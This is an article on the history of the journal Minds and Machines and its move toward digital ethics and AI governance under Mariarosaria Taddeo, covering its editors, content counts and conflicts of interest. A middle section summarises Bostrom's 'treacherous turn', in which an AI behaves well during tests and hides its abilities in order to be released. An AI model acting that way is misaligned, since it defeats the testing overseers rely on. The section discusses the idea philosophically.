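# Minds and Machines under Mariarosaria Taddeo: the journal's move toward digital ethics and AI governance

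## What kind of journal was Minds and Machines before 2016?

*Minds and Machines* is a quarterly academic journal, published by Springer, about the philosophy of artificial intelligence, computing and cognitive science. Before 2016, it mostly covered questions such as whether machines can think, what computation is and how minds represent the world. Ethics was a smaller part of its coverage. Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute became editor-in-chief in 2016, and the journal has since become known for papers on digital ethics (the study of moral problems that data, algorithms and digital technologies raise) and AI governance (the laws, standards, audits and institutional rules that steer how people develop and use AI).

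### Founding, publisher and editors

James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota Duluth, founded the journal and edited it until 2000. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' catalogue entry *Minds and machines* dates the first issue to February 1991. According to Fetzer's *Curriculum Vitae for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Science*, the journal encouraged "strong stands on controversial issues" and replies to papers it had printed. The CV also records the journal's list of subjects, which ended with the ethical aspects of artificial intelligence.

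In the same year Fetzer founded the Society for Machines and Mentality, a professional body for philosophers interested in whether machines can think or have minds. *Announcing a new society Society for Machines and Mentality* (1991), a notice in the journal's first volume, introduced it to readers. The Society held its first annual meeting that December, usually met alongside the American Philosophical Association, and had just over a hundred members when Fetzer drew up the CV. In 2009 it became a special interest group of the larger International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) under an agreement that, according to IACAP, also made *Minds and Machines* one of IACAP's official journals.

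The journal's first publisher was Kluwer Academic Publishers of Dordrecht. In 2003 the investment firms Cinven and Candover came to own both Kluwer and the much larger Springer group, and that September Kluwer and Springer's *Press Release re. Kluwer/Springer merger* (2003) announced that the two would begin to merge in spring 2004. The trade magazine Research Information reported that Derk Haank started the process when he became Springer's chief executive in February 2004, and Cinven's *Springer* describes the combined company as the product of that merger. The journal passed to Springer through this merger, not in 2021 as some online sources say. Articles in its 2004 volume still carry a Kluwer copyright line, but by January 2007 the website Conscious Robots was listing Springer Netherlands as the publisher.

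James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, succeeded Fetzer and ran the journal from 2001 to 2010, according to Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing*. He was also president of the Society for Machines and Mentality for the first years of that term. Gregory Wheeler followed, from 2011 to 2016. World Science Festival's *Gregory Wheeler* describes him as a logician who specialises in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of knowledge and rational belief.

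When Wheeler took over the journal, he ​used *Editorial* (2011) to set out a programme called "scientific philosophy", meaning philosophical work that draws on the computational and cognitive sciences and tries to advance them. Older philosophy of AI had often commented from outside. Wheeler listed "the ethical ramifications of possible future technologies" among the field's former concerns. The topics he proposed for the future included causal reasoning, decision theory, machine learning and moral psychology, but not computer ethics, which was Moor's own subject.

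An editor's powers limit what such a programme can do. An editor-in-chief picks the other editors, decides which submissions go to expert reviewers and makes the final decision on publication, but can only choose among the papers that philosophers send in. For a special issue, which covers one theme, guest editors do much of this work. They usually propose the subject, invite authors or put out a call for papers, organise the reviewing and write an introduction, while the editor-in-chief approves the plan. A special issue is therefore weaker evidence of the editor-in-chief's interests than a run of ordinary issues.

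### The volumes for 2014 and 2015

The last two full volumes before the change of editor give a fair picture of the journal under Wheeler. Volume 24 (2014), as listed in the online computer science bibliography dblp, opens with a symposium on *The Philosophy of Information* by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. Contributors discussed Floridi's method of describing systems at different levels of abstraction, and whether reality is fundamentally made of information or computation.

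The longest paper of the year, 46 pages by Drew McDermott, was about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Philosophers have long imagined a program that would pass by storing a sensible reply to every conversation that could occur within the time limit and looking up the right one. If such a program could pass, passing would not prove intelligence, since looking things up in a table takes none. McDermott examined the claim that it could pass.

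Several other papers dealt with the theory of computation. Aran Nayebi criticised the hypercomputation movement, whose members study devices that would compute what no Turing machine can. (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's abstract model of step-by-step calculation, and the usual standard for what is computable.) Whit Schonbein distinguished different senses of "analog" and "digital" representation. Kenneth Paap and Derek Partridge argued that people do not need recursion, the nesting of structures inside structures of the same kind, to process language. In an exchange of the sort Fetzer had wanted, Andreas Elpidorou challenged Fred Adams and Rebecca Garrison over what makes a process cognitive, and they replied a few pages later.

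The 2015 volume ranged further from machines. According to dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 25*, M. Chirimuuta guest-edited its May issue, a special issue on the philosophy of colour. Two of the papers discussed rival accounts of what colours are. Colour physicalism holds that they are physical properties of things, and colour relationalism that they are relations between things and those who see them. Chirimuuta also wrote a paper for the issue with Frederick Kingdom on what colour vision is for. None of the five papers mentions machines in its title. Elsewhere in the volume, Michael Cerullo asked what happens to personal identity if someone uploads a mind and the copies branch, and Mark Pexton wrote about emergence in a universe where every physical process is a computation. Umut Baysan's survey of realization relations, the ways in which one property can underlie another, would have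 suited a metaphysics journal.

The journal published eight book reviews in the first year and nine in the second. The books covered brain wiring, consciousness, metacognition and logic, and one was Alvin Plantinga's defence of religious belief against the charge that it conflicts with science. Only some of this material clearly reflects Wheeler's programme, which suggests that an editor's stated aims only loosely determine what a philosophy journal publishes.

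### Ethics and AI risk

The strongest early link to ethics was Moor, whose 1985 paper *What Is Computer Ethics?* defined the field as analyzing the nature and social impact of computer technology, and formulating and justifying policies for its ethical use. On Moor's account, a typical problem begins with a policy vacuum, in which computers let people do new things but the rules for those things are poor or missing. Applying a ready-made ethical theory seldom fills the vacuum, because the underlying concepts are confused. For example, a legislator who wants to protect computer programs can't write a sensible policy on owning them until someone settles whether a program is the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally covers, a process, which a patent covers, or an algorithm that nobody can own. By contrast, a burglar who steals an office computer raises no problem of computer ethics,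 since everyone knows what has happened and which rules apply.

Moor also gave two reasons to expect many such vacuums. The first was that computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. He therefore expected computers to spread into most institutions and change them. His example was the 1984 US presidential election, when television networks used computers to project the winner while people were still voting in more than half the states. The question was changing from how well computers count votes to what a fair election is. The second reason was that most of what a computer does is invisible. One programmer, for example, had stolen from a bank by having its computer pay the fractions of a cent left over from rounding interest into the programmer's own account.

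Later Moor turned from the conduct of people who use computers to the conduct of the machines. Writing while still editor, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

- An ethical impact agent has effects that are good or bad, whether or not anyone intended them. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
- An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out.
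- An explicit ethical agent could identify the morally relevant facts of a situation and work out what to do when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Moor thought research should aim at explicit agents, which were an ambitious enough goal to be interesting but did not require building a conscious machine. Researchers could judge such an agent empirically, by comparing its decisions with human judgments and assessing the reasons it gave. Moor regarded computers' lack of common sense as probably the most serious objection, and added that there might be decisions even a competent machine should not make. For example, a person could reasonably want to choose their own dinner even if a robot would choose it well.

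The first paper appeared in the journal *Metaphilosophy* and the second in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, so they are evidence of the editor's interests rather than of what *Minds and Machines* published. But the journal did publish work of this kind under Moor, including Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 16* lists a 2006 paper by Robert and Linda Sparrow on robots in the care of the elderly, and dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 17* opens with Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's report on the state of machine ethics, the attempt to build ethical reasoning into machines.

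The journal continued to publish on this subject under Wheeler. In *A Prospective Framework for the Design of Ideal Artificial Moral Agents* (2015), Wiltshire observed that researchers in machine morality did not agree on what an ideal moral agent would be, and proposed the hero as a model. The paper first explains human heroism as an interaction between a person's strengths of character and a situation that lets them use those strengths. It then sketches how a robot might be heroic, using a connectionist model (a network of simple linked units). Because there were few examples of moral behaviour in real robots, Wiltshire took cases from film and fiction.

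The journal had also begun to publish work on AI risk by then. In 2012 it published "The Superintelligent Will" by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which later supplied part of the argument of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The August 2015 issue carried two responses to the book. Danaher's "Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters" begins by setting out Bostrom's case. He argues that the first machine far more intelligent than humans might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Nobody can count on the machine to be kind, in his view, because almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Whatever its goal, it would probably seek more resources, including those that people need to live. Bostrom also argues that testing the machine in a closed environment, and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times, would not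 prove it safe. A clever enough machine with hostile goals would behave well during the tests in order to get out, a danger he calls the "treacherous turn".

Danaher compared this answer with sceptical theism in the philosophy of religion. Atheists argue that some suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little about possible goods to draw that inference. Bostrom likewise denies that we can infer that a machine is benevolent because it seems so. Critics say that sceptical theism leads to moral paralysis, since a believer who finds a child in agony cannot rule out that helping would prevent some greater good. Danaher saw a similar problem for Bostrom, because if machines can hide their abilities, then any existing system, even IBM's quiz-playing Watson, might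 already be dangerous and waiting to act.

One may find this conclusion absurd, like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow, and go back to trusting careful tests. Or one may accept it, in which case Bostrom is not worried enough and all AI research should stop, because even apparent benefits would not prove safety. Danaher did not choose between these options, and asked participants in the debate to settle how likely a scenario must be before it counts. The dilemma depends on reading Bostrom as claiming that the possibility of a treacherous turn undermines any amount of test evidence. If Bostrom merely meant that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence, one can distrust the tests without suspecting every machine. Danaher allowed that some amount of evidence might satisfy Bostrom, but gave four reasons for the stronger reading. Bostrom uses the idea against several proposals for controlling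 a machine, thinks designers might not notice the problem, and warns readers not to interpret it "too narrowly". The stronger reading also fits Bostrom's wider view that people should take a threat to humanity's survival seriously even when it is unlikely.

The other response was a review, Thorn's *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, which summarised the book chapter by chapter and raised one objection, about how a safe machine should form its beliefs. A machine with good goals could still do great harm if it was deluded about the world. Bostrom assumed that the machine would be Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a prior probability P(H) for each hypothesis H and, on learning evidence E, replaces it with P(H | E), the probability of H given E. Formal results show that, with enough varied evidence, machines with somewhat different priors end up with nearly the same beliefs, so Bostrom thought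 small errors in the priors would stop mattering. Thorn pointed out that the machine needs a standard for when to treat E as evident before it can update on E, and that Bostrom had not provided one. Designers also could not leave the machine to discover the right values and decision theory for itself, since it would need sound standards of belief to do that.

The objection implied that the problem was harder than Bostrom supposed. Thorn accepted the book's main thesis that AI poses a significant risk to humanity's future, and concluded that people should take the warnings seriously because the stakes were high and the probabilities hard to estimate. Thorn and a colleague were about to teach a philosophy course from the book, covering a chapter a week.

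## What did Taddeo bring to the journal, and how close is it to Oxford's digital-ethics researchers?

Mariarosaria Taddeo, who succeeded Wheeler, specialises in digital ethics, particularly in cybersecurity, conflict between states and national defence. Her Oxford Internet Institute staff profile, *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*, dates her editorship from 2016 and still listed her as editor-in-chief in 2026.

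Her early training was closer to the journal's older interests. At the University of Bari she wrote a master's thesis on the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols a computer manipulates could mean anything to the computer itself, not only to the people who read its output. Her doctorate at Padua was on trust in distributed artificial systems, in which many programs or machines work together. She then held a fellowship at the University of Hertfordshire to study information warfare, and another at Warwick in cybersecurity and ethics.

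Taddeo joined the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) as a researcher in January 2016, so she was fairly junior when she began editing the journal. She became a research fellow in 2017, an associate professor in 2020 and Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies in 2023. Cyber Security Oxford's *Mariarosaria Taddeo* describes her as deputy director of the Digital Ethics Lab, an OII research group, and a faculty fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. From 2021 to 2025 she also held an ethics fellowship at the Turing Institute named after Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She has sat on the ministry's ethics advisory panel since 2021.

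### The editorials

Taddeo's first editorial, "Philosophy and Computing in Information Societies", took up two pages of the September 2016 issue. Philosophy and computing had been the journal's subjects from the start, but the title placed them in the context of societies that run on information technology. The issue's seven research papers were of the older kind. According to dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 26*, they included a theorem about computationalism (the view that the mind is a kind of computer), a discussion of whether some truths lie beyond human understanding, and another paper on colour relationalism. All seven had appeared online between December 2015 and June 2016, before the editorial, and Wheeler had probably accepted many of them.

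In December 2016 she turned to her own speciality with "On the Risks of Relying on Analogies to Understand Cyber Conflicts". Politicians and soldiers often compare attacks on computer networks to older kinds of war, which can mislead them about deterrence. A state deters an attack by convincing its rivals that attacking would do them more harm than good, usually because the state would hit back. In describing a pilot study on cyber deterrence, one of Taddeo's projects there, the Oxford Internet Institute attributes the weakness of conventional strategies online to anonymity, global reach, and the distributed and interconnected nature of the networks. A threat to hit back means little to an attacker whom the victim can't identify, and a counter-attack on connected networks may damage bystanders. In September 2017 Taddeo took up a different means of deterrence in "Deterrence by Norms to Stop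 Interstate Cyber Attacks", where norms are shared rules about what states may do to one another.

Taddeo wrote an editorial for every issue of 2017, according to dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 27*. The March editorial was about data philanthropy, in which companies donate data for public purposes, and how it relates to individual rights. The two can conflict. For example, phone records might help health officials follow an epidemic, but they also show where particular people have been. The June editorial was about cyber conflicts and political power. In December she returned to the subject of her doctorate with "Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly".

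Taddeo wrote no editorials for the journal in 2018 and three in 2019. According to dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 29*, they covered the civic role of online service providers, three ethical challenges of using AI in cybersecurity, and whether cybersecurity is a public good. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others, as with street lighting. Private firms tend to supply too little of it because people can benefit without paying. If cybersecurity is a public good, governments have a reason to fund it or require it by law rather than let each company decide how much protection to buy.

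The tenth editorial, in June 2020, covered the ethical governance of digital technology during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. According to dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 30*, fourteen researchers in the same issue used a simulated population to study the pandemic's combined effects on health, society and the economy.

Half of the ten editorials were about cyber conflict or cybersecurity, and none after the first had a title about the mind, cognition or the theory of computation. They had little to do with the papers they preceded. The one on data philanthropy came before a special issue on reasoning with imperfect information, and the one on service providers came before a special issue on computer simulation. They were more like a columnist's articles than Wheeler's programme for the journal. Authors who read them would have learned that the new editor cared about ethics and policy,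 which may have encouraged some submissions. But the 2022 to 2024 volumes contain no editorials by her, so any such influence was strongest in her first four years.

### Floridi and the journal

Apart from Taddeo, the journal's closest link to Oxford's digital-ethics researchers is Luciano Floridi, whose book was the subject of the 2014 symposium. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi* lists him as a professor there from May 2013 to July 2023. He was the institute's director of research until December 2016, so he held that post when Taddeo arrived and when she became editor. He directed the Digital Ethics Lab from May 2017 to June 2021, with Taddeo as his deputy. She was already the journal's editor by then, so her role at the lab can't have led to that appointment.

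Taddeo and Floridi had been at some of the same universities before Oxford. Floridi was an associate professor of logic at Bari from 2002 to 2008 and a professor at Hertfordshire from 2009 to 2014. Both were also faculty fellows of the Turing Institute. They have continued to work together since he left Oxford, and in 2025 they published *A Companion to Digital Ethics* as joint editors.

Floridi published regularly in the journal long before Taddeo ran it. Moor published Floridi's 2004 paper with Sanders on the morality of artificial agents. "The Method of Levels of Abstraction" (2008, listed on PhilArchive) set out the method that the symposium's contributors later debated. In 2009 Floridi, Taddeo and Matteo Turilli assessed the 2008 Loebner contest, in which computer programs attempt the Turing test. They called the test "Still an Impossible Challenge for All Machines and Some Judges",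 according to dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 19*. Floridi was president of IACAP from 2006 to 2010, so he led the association when it made the 2009 agreement with the Society for Machines and Mentality.

He has also been editor-in-chief of *Philosophy & Technology*, another Springer journal, since 2010. Some of the people listed on its *Editors* page have published in *Minds and Machines* under Taddeo. Giuseppe Primiero, a member of the executive board, did so in 2017, 2019 and 2024, and Alexander Blanchard, the associate editor for ethics, policy and technology, did so in 2023. Primiero's papers, however, were about computation and simulation and would have suited *Minds and Machines* under any of its editors.

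### Floridi's share of the articles

The table shows how many articles Floridi wrote or co-wrote in each volume from 2017 to 2024. The count includes commentaries and replies but leaves out editorials, introductions to special issues, book reviews, corrections and one withdrawn paper. For 2021, it covers only the first three of four issues.

| Year | Articles | By Floridi, alone or with others | Share |
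|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| 2018 | 33 | 1 | 3% |
| 2019 | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| 2020 | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| 2021 (issues 1–3) | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| 2022 | 31 | 3 | 10% |
| 2023 | 33 | 5 | 15% |
| 2024 | 51 | 6 | 12% |

Floridi wrote or co-wrote 27 of the 252 articles the journal published from 2017 to 2024, or about one in nine. He had one of the 30 articles in 2009 and none of the 21 in 2016. The next most frequent author from 2017 to 2024, David Watson, had six, five of them with Floridi.

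Two of Floridi's three papers in 2017 were philosophical theory, one defending a kind of non-naturalism and the other discussing the logic of design. The third, with Carl Öhman, was about the companies that make money from what dead people leave behind online. His only paper of 2018, in dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 28*, was AI4People, an ethical framework for AI that he wrote with twelve others.

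Later papers were often about particular laws and institutions. dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 32* lists one on the role of audits in the European Union's proposed AI regulation and another comparing that regulation with an American bill on algorithmic accountability. dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 33* includes 2023 papers on the board that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post and on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 34* includes papers on undersea cables and on AI inside political parties. Floridi's group therefore supplied part of the journal's new material on AI governance, on subjects close to those Taddeo had raised in her editorials.

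Counting articles overstates Floridi's presence because some of his were short. In 2020, for example, he had 11% of the articles but only about 7% of the pages. The count also understates his circle's presence, since his co-authors published in the journal without him. In 2019 Watson wrote about the habit of describing AI in human terms, and in 2024 Öhman wrote about AI as an authority built from the past.

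Not all of these papers count as Oxford work. Floridi became founding director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center in July 2023, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023) announced that he would join Yale that autumn. The college still called him director of the Digital Ethics Lab, two years after the end date the institute gives. All six papers of 2024 appeared after the move, as did the four that researchr's *Journal* lists among the first 33 items of 2025. Some of the 2023 papers may have been finished at Oxford and printed later. From 2024 on, "Floridi's collaborators" is a safer description than "an Oxford group".

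His share of the journal rose from 8% in 2017 to 2020, when he was director of the Lab for nearly the whole period, to 12% in 2022 to 2024, after he had given up that post. If he owed his place in the journal to his position over Taddeo at Oxford, we would expect his share to have fallen. The figures fit better with a productive author who has many co-authors and has long published there, though they are also compatible with an editor who was well disposed to him throughout.

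### Conflicts of interest

An editor has a conflict of interest when a tie to an author could influence a decision about a paper, or could reasonably appear to. Standard examples are working in the same department and writing together. In academic publishing, the editor usually recuses themselves, and a colleague chooses the reviewers and makes the decision. Hiding the authors' names from the reviewers does not remove the conflict, because the editor still knows who wrote the paper.

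The concern is strongest for the years of the Digital Ethics Lab. Thirteen of the papers in the table came out between the June 2017 issue and the end of Floridi's directorship in June 2021. If Taddeo handled any of them herself, she was judging the work of Floridi, who ran the lab while she was his deputy. Rejecting a paper by someone in that position is awkward, and accepting it looks doubtful even when the paper is good. Recusal only reduces the problem, because an editor-in-chief picks the other editors, and they know the author is her colleague. Any favouritism would hurt authors without connections, who can't see how the journal treated other submissions.

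On the other hand, the philosophy of computing is a small field, and a rule against publishing close colleagues would have excluded Floridi, one of its best-known members, from a journal that had printed his work under Moor. He is the last-named author on thirteen of his fourteen papers from 2022 to 2024, and in many fields that place goes to the senior member of a team. The rule would also have denied a natural outlet to the first-named authors, such as Jakob Mökander and Emmie Hine, because they worked with him. By 2024 the journal also had more room for everyone, publishing 51 articles that year compared with 27 in 2017.

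The share of published articles that come from Floridi's group depends on how many papers its members submit, so it can't show whether the editor favoured them. Someone who submits ten papers to a journal that accepts one in five will place two on average, without any favouritism. Better evidence would be a higher acceptance rate for the group than for other authors with work of similar quality, or a record of Taddeo deciding on the group's papers herself. Neither the acceptance rates nor the decision records are public. The published articles do show that the conflict of interest came up several times a year, often enough for the journal to need a fixed routine for handling it.

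Such a routine is feasible because the journal can call on philosophers elsewhere. For example, the University of Edinburgh's *Minds and Machines, Springer Nature (External organisation)* records that one of its academics joined the editorial board in May 2024. Some journals also print the name of the editor who handled each article, so readers can check whether a colleague of the authors made the decision.

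## How far did the contents and the scope statement change, and when?

From 2014 to 2016, two of the journal's 58 articles were about ethics or governance. From 2020 to 2024, about three in ten were, or four in ten counting doubtful cases. Most of the rise came between 2018 and 2020. The scope statement, which describes what the journal accepts, changed only after April 2024.

### The count

An ethics and governance paper is an article whose main question is what should be done about a technology, whether morally, legally or through policy. The count includes commentaries and replies but excludes editorials, introductions, book reviews, corrections and a 2018 article that the journal retracted.

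Most papers can be classified by title. Papers on machine ethics count because they are about how a machine ought to behave, and so do most papers on fairness and bias. Danaher's 2015 article on AI risk counts because its argument bears on whether AI research should stop. A case is doubtful if the title refers to a moral, legal or political matter but the paper's main question may be what something is, how it works or how to measure it. One example is Fabian Beigang's 2023 paper on an impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness, which could be classified as ethics or mathematics.

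Most of the contents lists come from dblp and researchr. For the last issue of 2021, the Dutch national library (Koninklijke Bibliotheek) lists nine items, and Springer Professional's *Issue 4/2021* (2021) shows which of them are the introduction and the correction. The 2025 row covers only the first 33 items of a volume that had at least 51, and the 2026 row covers only the first three articles.

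| Year | Articles | Clear cases | Doubtful cases | Share, clear only | Share, with doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2015 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| 2016 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2017 | 27 | 4 | 1 | 15% | 19% |
| 2018 | 33 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 9% |
| 2019 | 28 | 5 | 3 | 18% | 29% |
| 2020 | 28 | 9 | 1 | 32% | 36% |
| 2021 | 28 | 10 | 5 | 36% | 54% |
| 2022 | 31 | 8 | 2 | 26% | 32% |
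| 2023 | 33 | 9 | 4 | 27% | 39% |
| 2024 | 51 | 14 | 9 | 27% | 45% |
| 2025 (part) | 31 | 11 | 4 | 35% | 48% |
| 2026 (part) | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – |

The three doubtful cases of 2019 belong to one exchange. Carl Öhman, Robert Gorwa and Floridi called for more research on bots that post prayers on Twitter, and two other authors replied. The papers are about ethics if their main question is whether believers should let software pray for them, but closer to the sociology of religion if it is how people worship online. Counting them raises the year's share from 18% to 29%.

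Julia Haas's "Moral Gridworlds", a proposal for modelling moral cognition in machines, is the one 2020 paper that is hard to classify. A gridworld is a simple simulated environment, divided into squares, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Such a model could help engineers build machines that behave well, but it could also help explain moral thinking, which would have interested the journal's earlier readers. Including the paper raises the 2020 share only from 32% to 36%.

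The main result does not depend on these decisions, since the share rises from 3% in 2014–2016 to 29% in 2020–2024 even without any doubtful cases. The trend after 2020 does depend on them. The share of clear cases alone did not grow further, at 32% in 2020 and 27% in 2024, but when doubtful cases are included, the share peaks in 2021, falls sharply and then climbs again.

The number of articles on the older subjects did not fall as coverage of ethics grew. Even if every doubtful case counts as ethics, the journal published 28 articles on other subjects in 2024, more than the 21 it published on all subjects in 2014.

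### Special issues and ordinary issues

All of the journal's 2017 ethics papers appeared in December, in a special issue on ethics and artificial intelligence. Its guest editors were the philosophers Paula Boddington and Peter Millican and the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. All three worked at Oxford, but not at the Oxford Internet Institute. One paper was about how a machine should act when people disagree about which moral theory is right. Others were about programs that trade on financial markets, when robots need legal rules as well as moral ones, and the language people use to discuss AI. The issue also included Öhman and Floridi's paper on the data of the dead.

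The last three articles in the issue were about something else. Selmer Bringsjord argued that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A commentary and a reply to a critic followed.

The ethics issue did not start a steady run of ethics papers. According to *Volumes and issues*, Springer's list of the journal's special issues, the first three issues of 2018 were about computation in neuroscience, causality in the sciences of mind and brain, and the nature of computers. Those issues contained 25 of that year's 33 articles, none of them about ethics. Of the eleven special issues listed from 2017 to 2022, only two mention ethics in their titles. The second, in September 2021, was about social robots.

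Special issues can therefore hide what was happening among the other submissions. The ordinary issues alone show a smoother rise:

- In 2017, none of the 5 articles in the one ordinary issue was clearly about ethics or governance.
- In 2018 it was 1 of 8, again from a single issue.
- In 2019 it was 5 of 20.
- In 2020 it was 9 of 18.

These numbers are small, so one or two papers would change the early percentages a good deal. Still, the change appears in 2019 and 2020, two to four years after Taddeo became editor. Some delay is normal, since a new editor inherits papers that a predecessor has accepted and authors take time to notice a change in editorial taste. The share later fell from half (7 of 14) in the first two issues of 2021 to about a third (8 of 23) in the ordinary issues of 2022.

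A later call for papers in Minds and Machines, on the unfairness of artificial intelligence, probably explains some of the increase in 2024. Its deadline was 31 May 2023. The five guest editors, all from the University of Amsterdam, worked in communication, law, logic, the humanities and the study of AI in society. Their introduction appeared in June 2025.

Nine titles in the 2024 volume mention fairness, unfairness, bias or discrimination, compared with one in 2023. The nine papers include work on disaster response systems and tools for detecting corruption. A March 2025 paper examined AMAS, a system that sorts Austrian jobseekers by their chances of finding work. Many of these papers fit the Amsterdam group's theme, though some may have reached the journal independently. Without the nine, 8 of the remaining 42 articles from 2024, or 19%, would be clearly about ethics and governance. The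 high numbers that year may therefore be due more to one call for papers than to a further change in the journal as a whole.

### What persisted

The 2018 issue "What is a Computer?" addressed a question that papers in the journal had discussed since its early years. The question matters because many philosophers and scientists hold that the brain is a computer. If almost any physical object counts as a computer under some description, we learn very little by calling the brain one. Paul Schweizer returned to such "triviality arguments" in 2019.

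William Rapaport's survey of definitions took up 42 pages of the 2018 issue. In the same issue, Cem Bozsahin rejected the view that computers are "syntax all the way down", which holds that they work only on the form of symbols, not their meaning. Rapaport defended that view in a reply the next year.

In December 2020 the journal published a special issue on the Turing test, with proposals to replace the human judges, make the test reciprocal or give machines the tasks that psychologists use to study animals. A February 2024 issue on the history of computing included Michael Friedman's paper on Leibniz and the stocking frame, an early knitting machine, and Cliff Jones's paper on early methods of proving that programs running at the same time work correctly. In March 2025 the journal published a paper on ChatGPT-4 in the Turing test.

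Machine learning also gave philosophers of science a practical reason to return to a subject they had long discussed, how prediction and explanation are related. The table does not show this change. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, introduced papers on machine learning in science, where astrophysicists use it to find rare objects in the sky and earth scientists use it to predict the weather. A program may predict such things very well without explaining them.

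Ten of the 31 articles published in 2022 were about explaining AI systems or how far people can understand what those systems do, compared with eight that were clearly about ethics and governance. In 2014, no title mentioned machine learning or explainable AI. The journal's move toward AI ethics was therefore part of a wider move toward the AI systems people were using, and much of the new work was epistemology (the theory of knowledge).

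Moor's influence also persisted. Six papers in the June 2025 issue, published in his memory, have his name in their titles. Deborah Johnson returned to his question of whether there are decisions computers should never make, and Herman Tavani discussed his framework for privacy. Richard Spinello wrote about "just consequentialism", Moor's view that people should choose among just policies by their consequences. Three of the six count as clear ethics and governance papers, so the 2025 figure partly reflects a tradition of computer ethics that is older than the journal.

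### The two scope statements

Conscious Robots' *Journal for Artificial Intelligence, Philosophy and Cognitive Science* reproduced the old scope statement in January 2007, when Moor was editor. On 27 April 2024, Springer's own copy, Minds and Machines' *Aims and scope*, still listed the same ten subjects in the same order. So for the first seven and a half years of Taddeo's editorship, the journal's published scope was one she had inherited.

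The new version appears in the academic directory MyHuiban, in an entry last updated on 26 December 2025, so the journal adopted it at some point in the twenty months between those dates. A Springer overview page with download figures for 2023 also used the old wording, which was therefore still in use after the end of that year. The old subtitle, "Journal for Artificial Intelligence, Philosophy and Cognitive Science", remained on the publisher's list of volumes after the 2025 volume had begun.

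| Old subject | New subject |
|---|---|
| Machines and Mentality | Dropped |
| Knowledge and Its Representation | Unchanged |
| Epistemic Aspects of Computer Programming | Epistemic Aspects of Computer Science and Data Science |
| Connectionist Conceptions | Dropped |
| Artificial Intelligence and Epistemology | Unchanged |
| Computer Methodology | Dropped |
| Computational Approaches to Philosophical Issues | Unchanged |
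| Philosophy of Computer Science | Philosophy of Computer Science and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence |
| Simulation and Modelling | Unchanged |
| Ethical Aspects of Artificial Intelligence | Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence |
| – | Cognitive Philosophy |
| – | Digital Ethics |

The old list already included ethics, as its last item. In the new list, ethics has two of the nine places, and there is a new entry for governance, which covers laws, audits and institutions as well as moral questions. The new list is alphabetical, so the higher position of ethics doesn't indicate greater priority.

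The three deletions changed the scope less than they appear to. "Connectionist Conceptions" referred to network models of the mind. Such networks are the basis of modern deep learning, and the journal was still publishing papers about them, including one in 2023 on how a deep network's internal states could come to represent anything. "Cognitive Philosophy" covers some of the same ground as "Machines and Mentality", though it does not specifically invite papers on whether machines can have minds. "Machines and Mentality" was also part of the name of the society Fetzer had founded, so deleting it removed a visible link to the journal's origins.

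The introductory text changed more than the list. The old statement described the journal as a forum for debate on "important and controversial issues" and named specific subjects only in the list. The new one begins with "the relation between human beings and technologies" and then describes *Minds and Machines* as a philosophy journal. The journal now invites conceptual analyses where cognitive philosophy, logic, epistemology and ethics meet computer and data science. Two of the four sample topics are ethical: the moral status of AI agents, and the ethical and social implications of digital technologies in fields "ranging from healthcare to defence". Defence is Taddeo's speciality. The other two are how digital technologies help people understand cognition, and what kind of knowledge computer science and data science provide.

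The rules for authors changed as well. The old statement encouraged authors to take strong stands, allowed unusually long articles and invited review essays on current problems. The new one drops all three, although the journal still welcomes critical responses to papers it has published. It adds commentaries of up to 4,000 words, which suit short pieces on a new law or technology. It also promises double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, whereas the 2007 text said only that all submissions would be reviewed.

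The contents changed at least four years before the scope statement did, so the new wording cannot have attracted the ethics papers of 2019 and 2020. It is better understood as a description of what the journal had become, though it may still influence future submissions.

### Growth in the rest of the field

The journal's contents might have changed under any editor, because philosophers and other scholars began writing more about AI ethics in these years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes work on AI's impact on society as having made "beginnings". It cites examples of this work from 2018 and 2019, and examples of policy recommendations from 2019. These dates fall just before and during the rise in the journal's ordinary issues, so the timing fits this explanation well.

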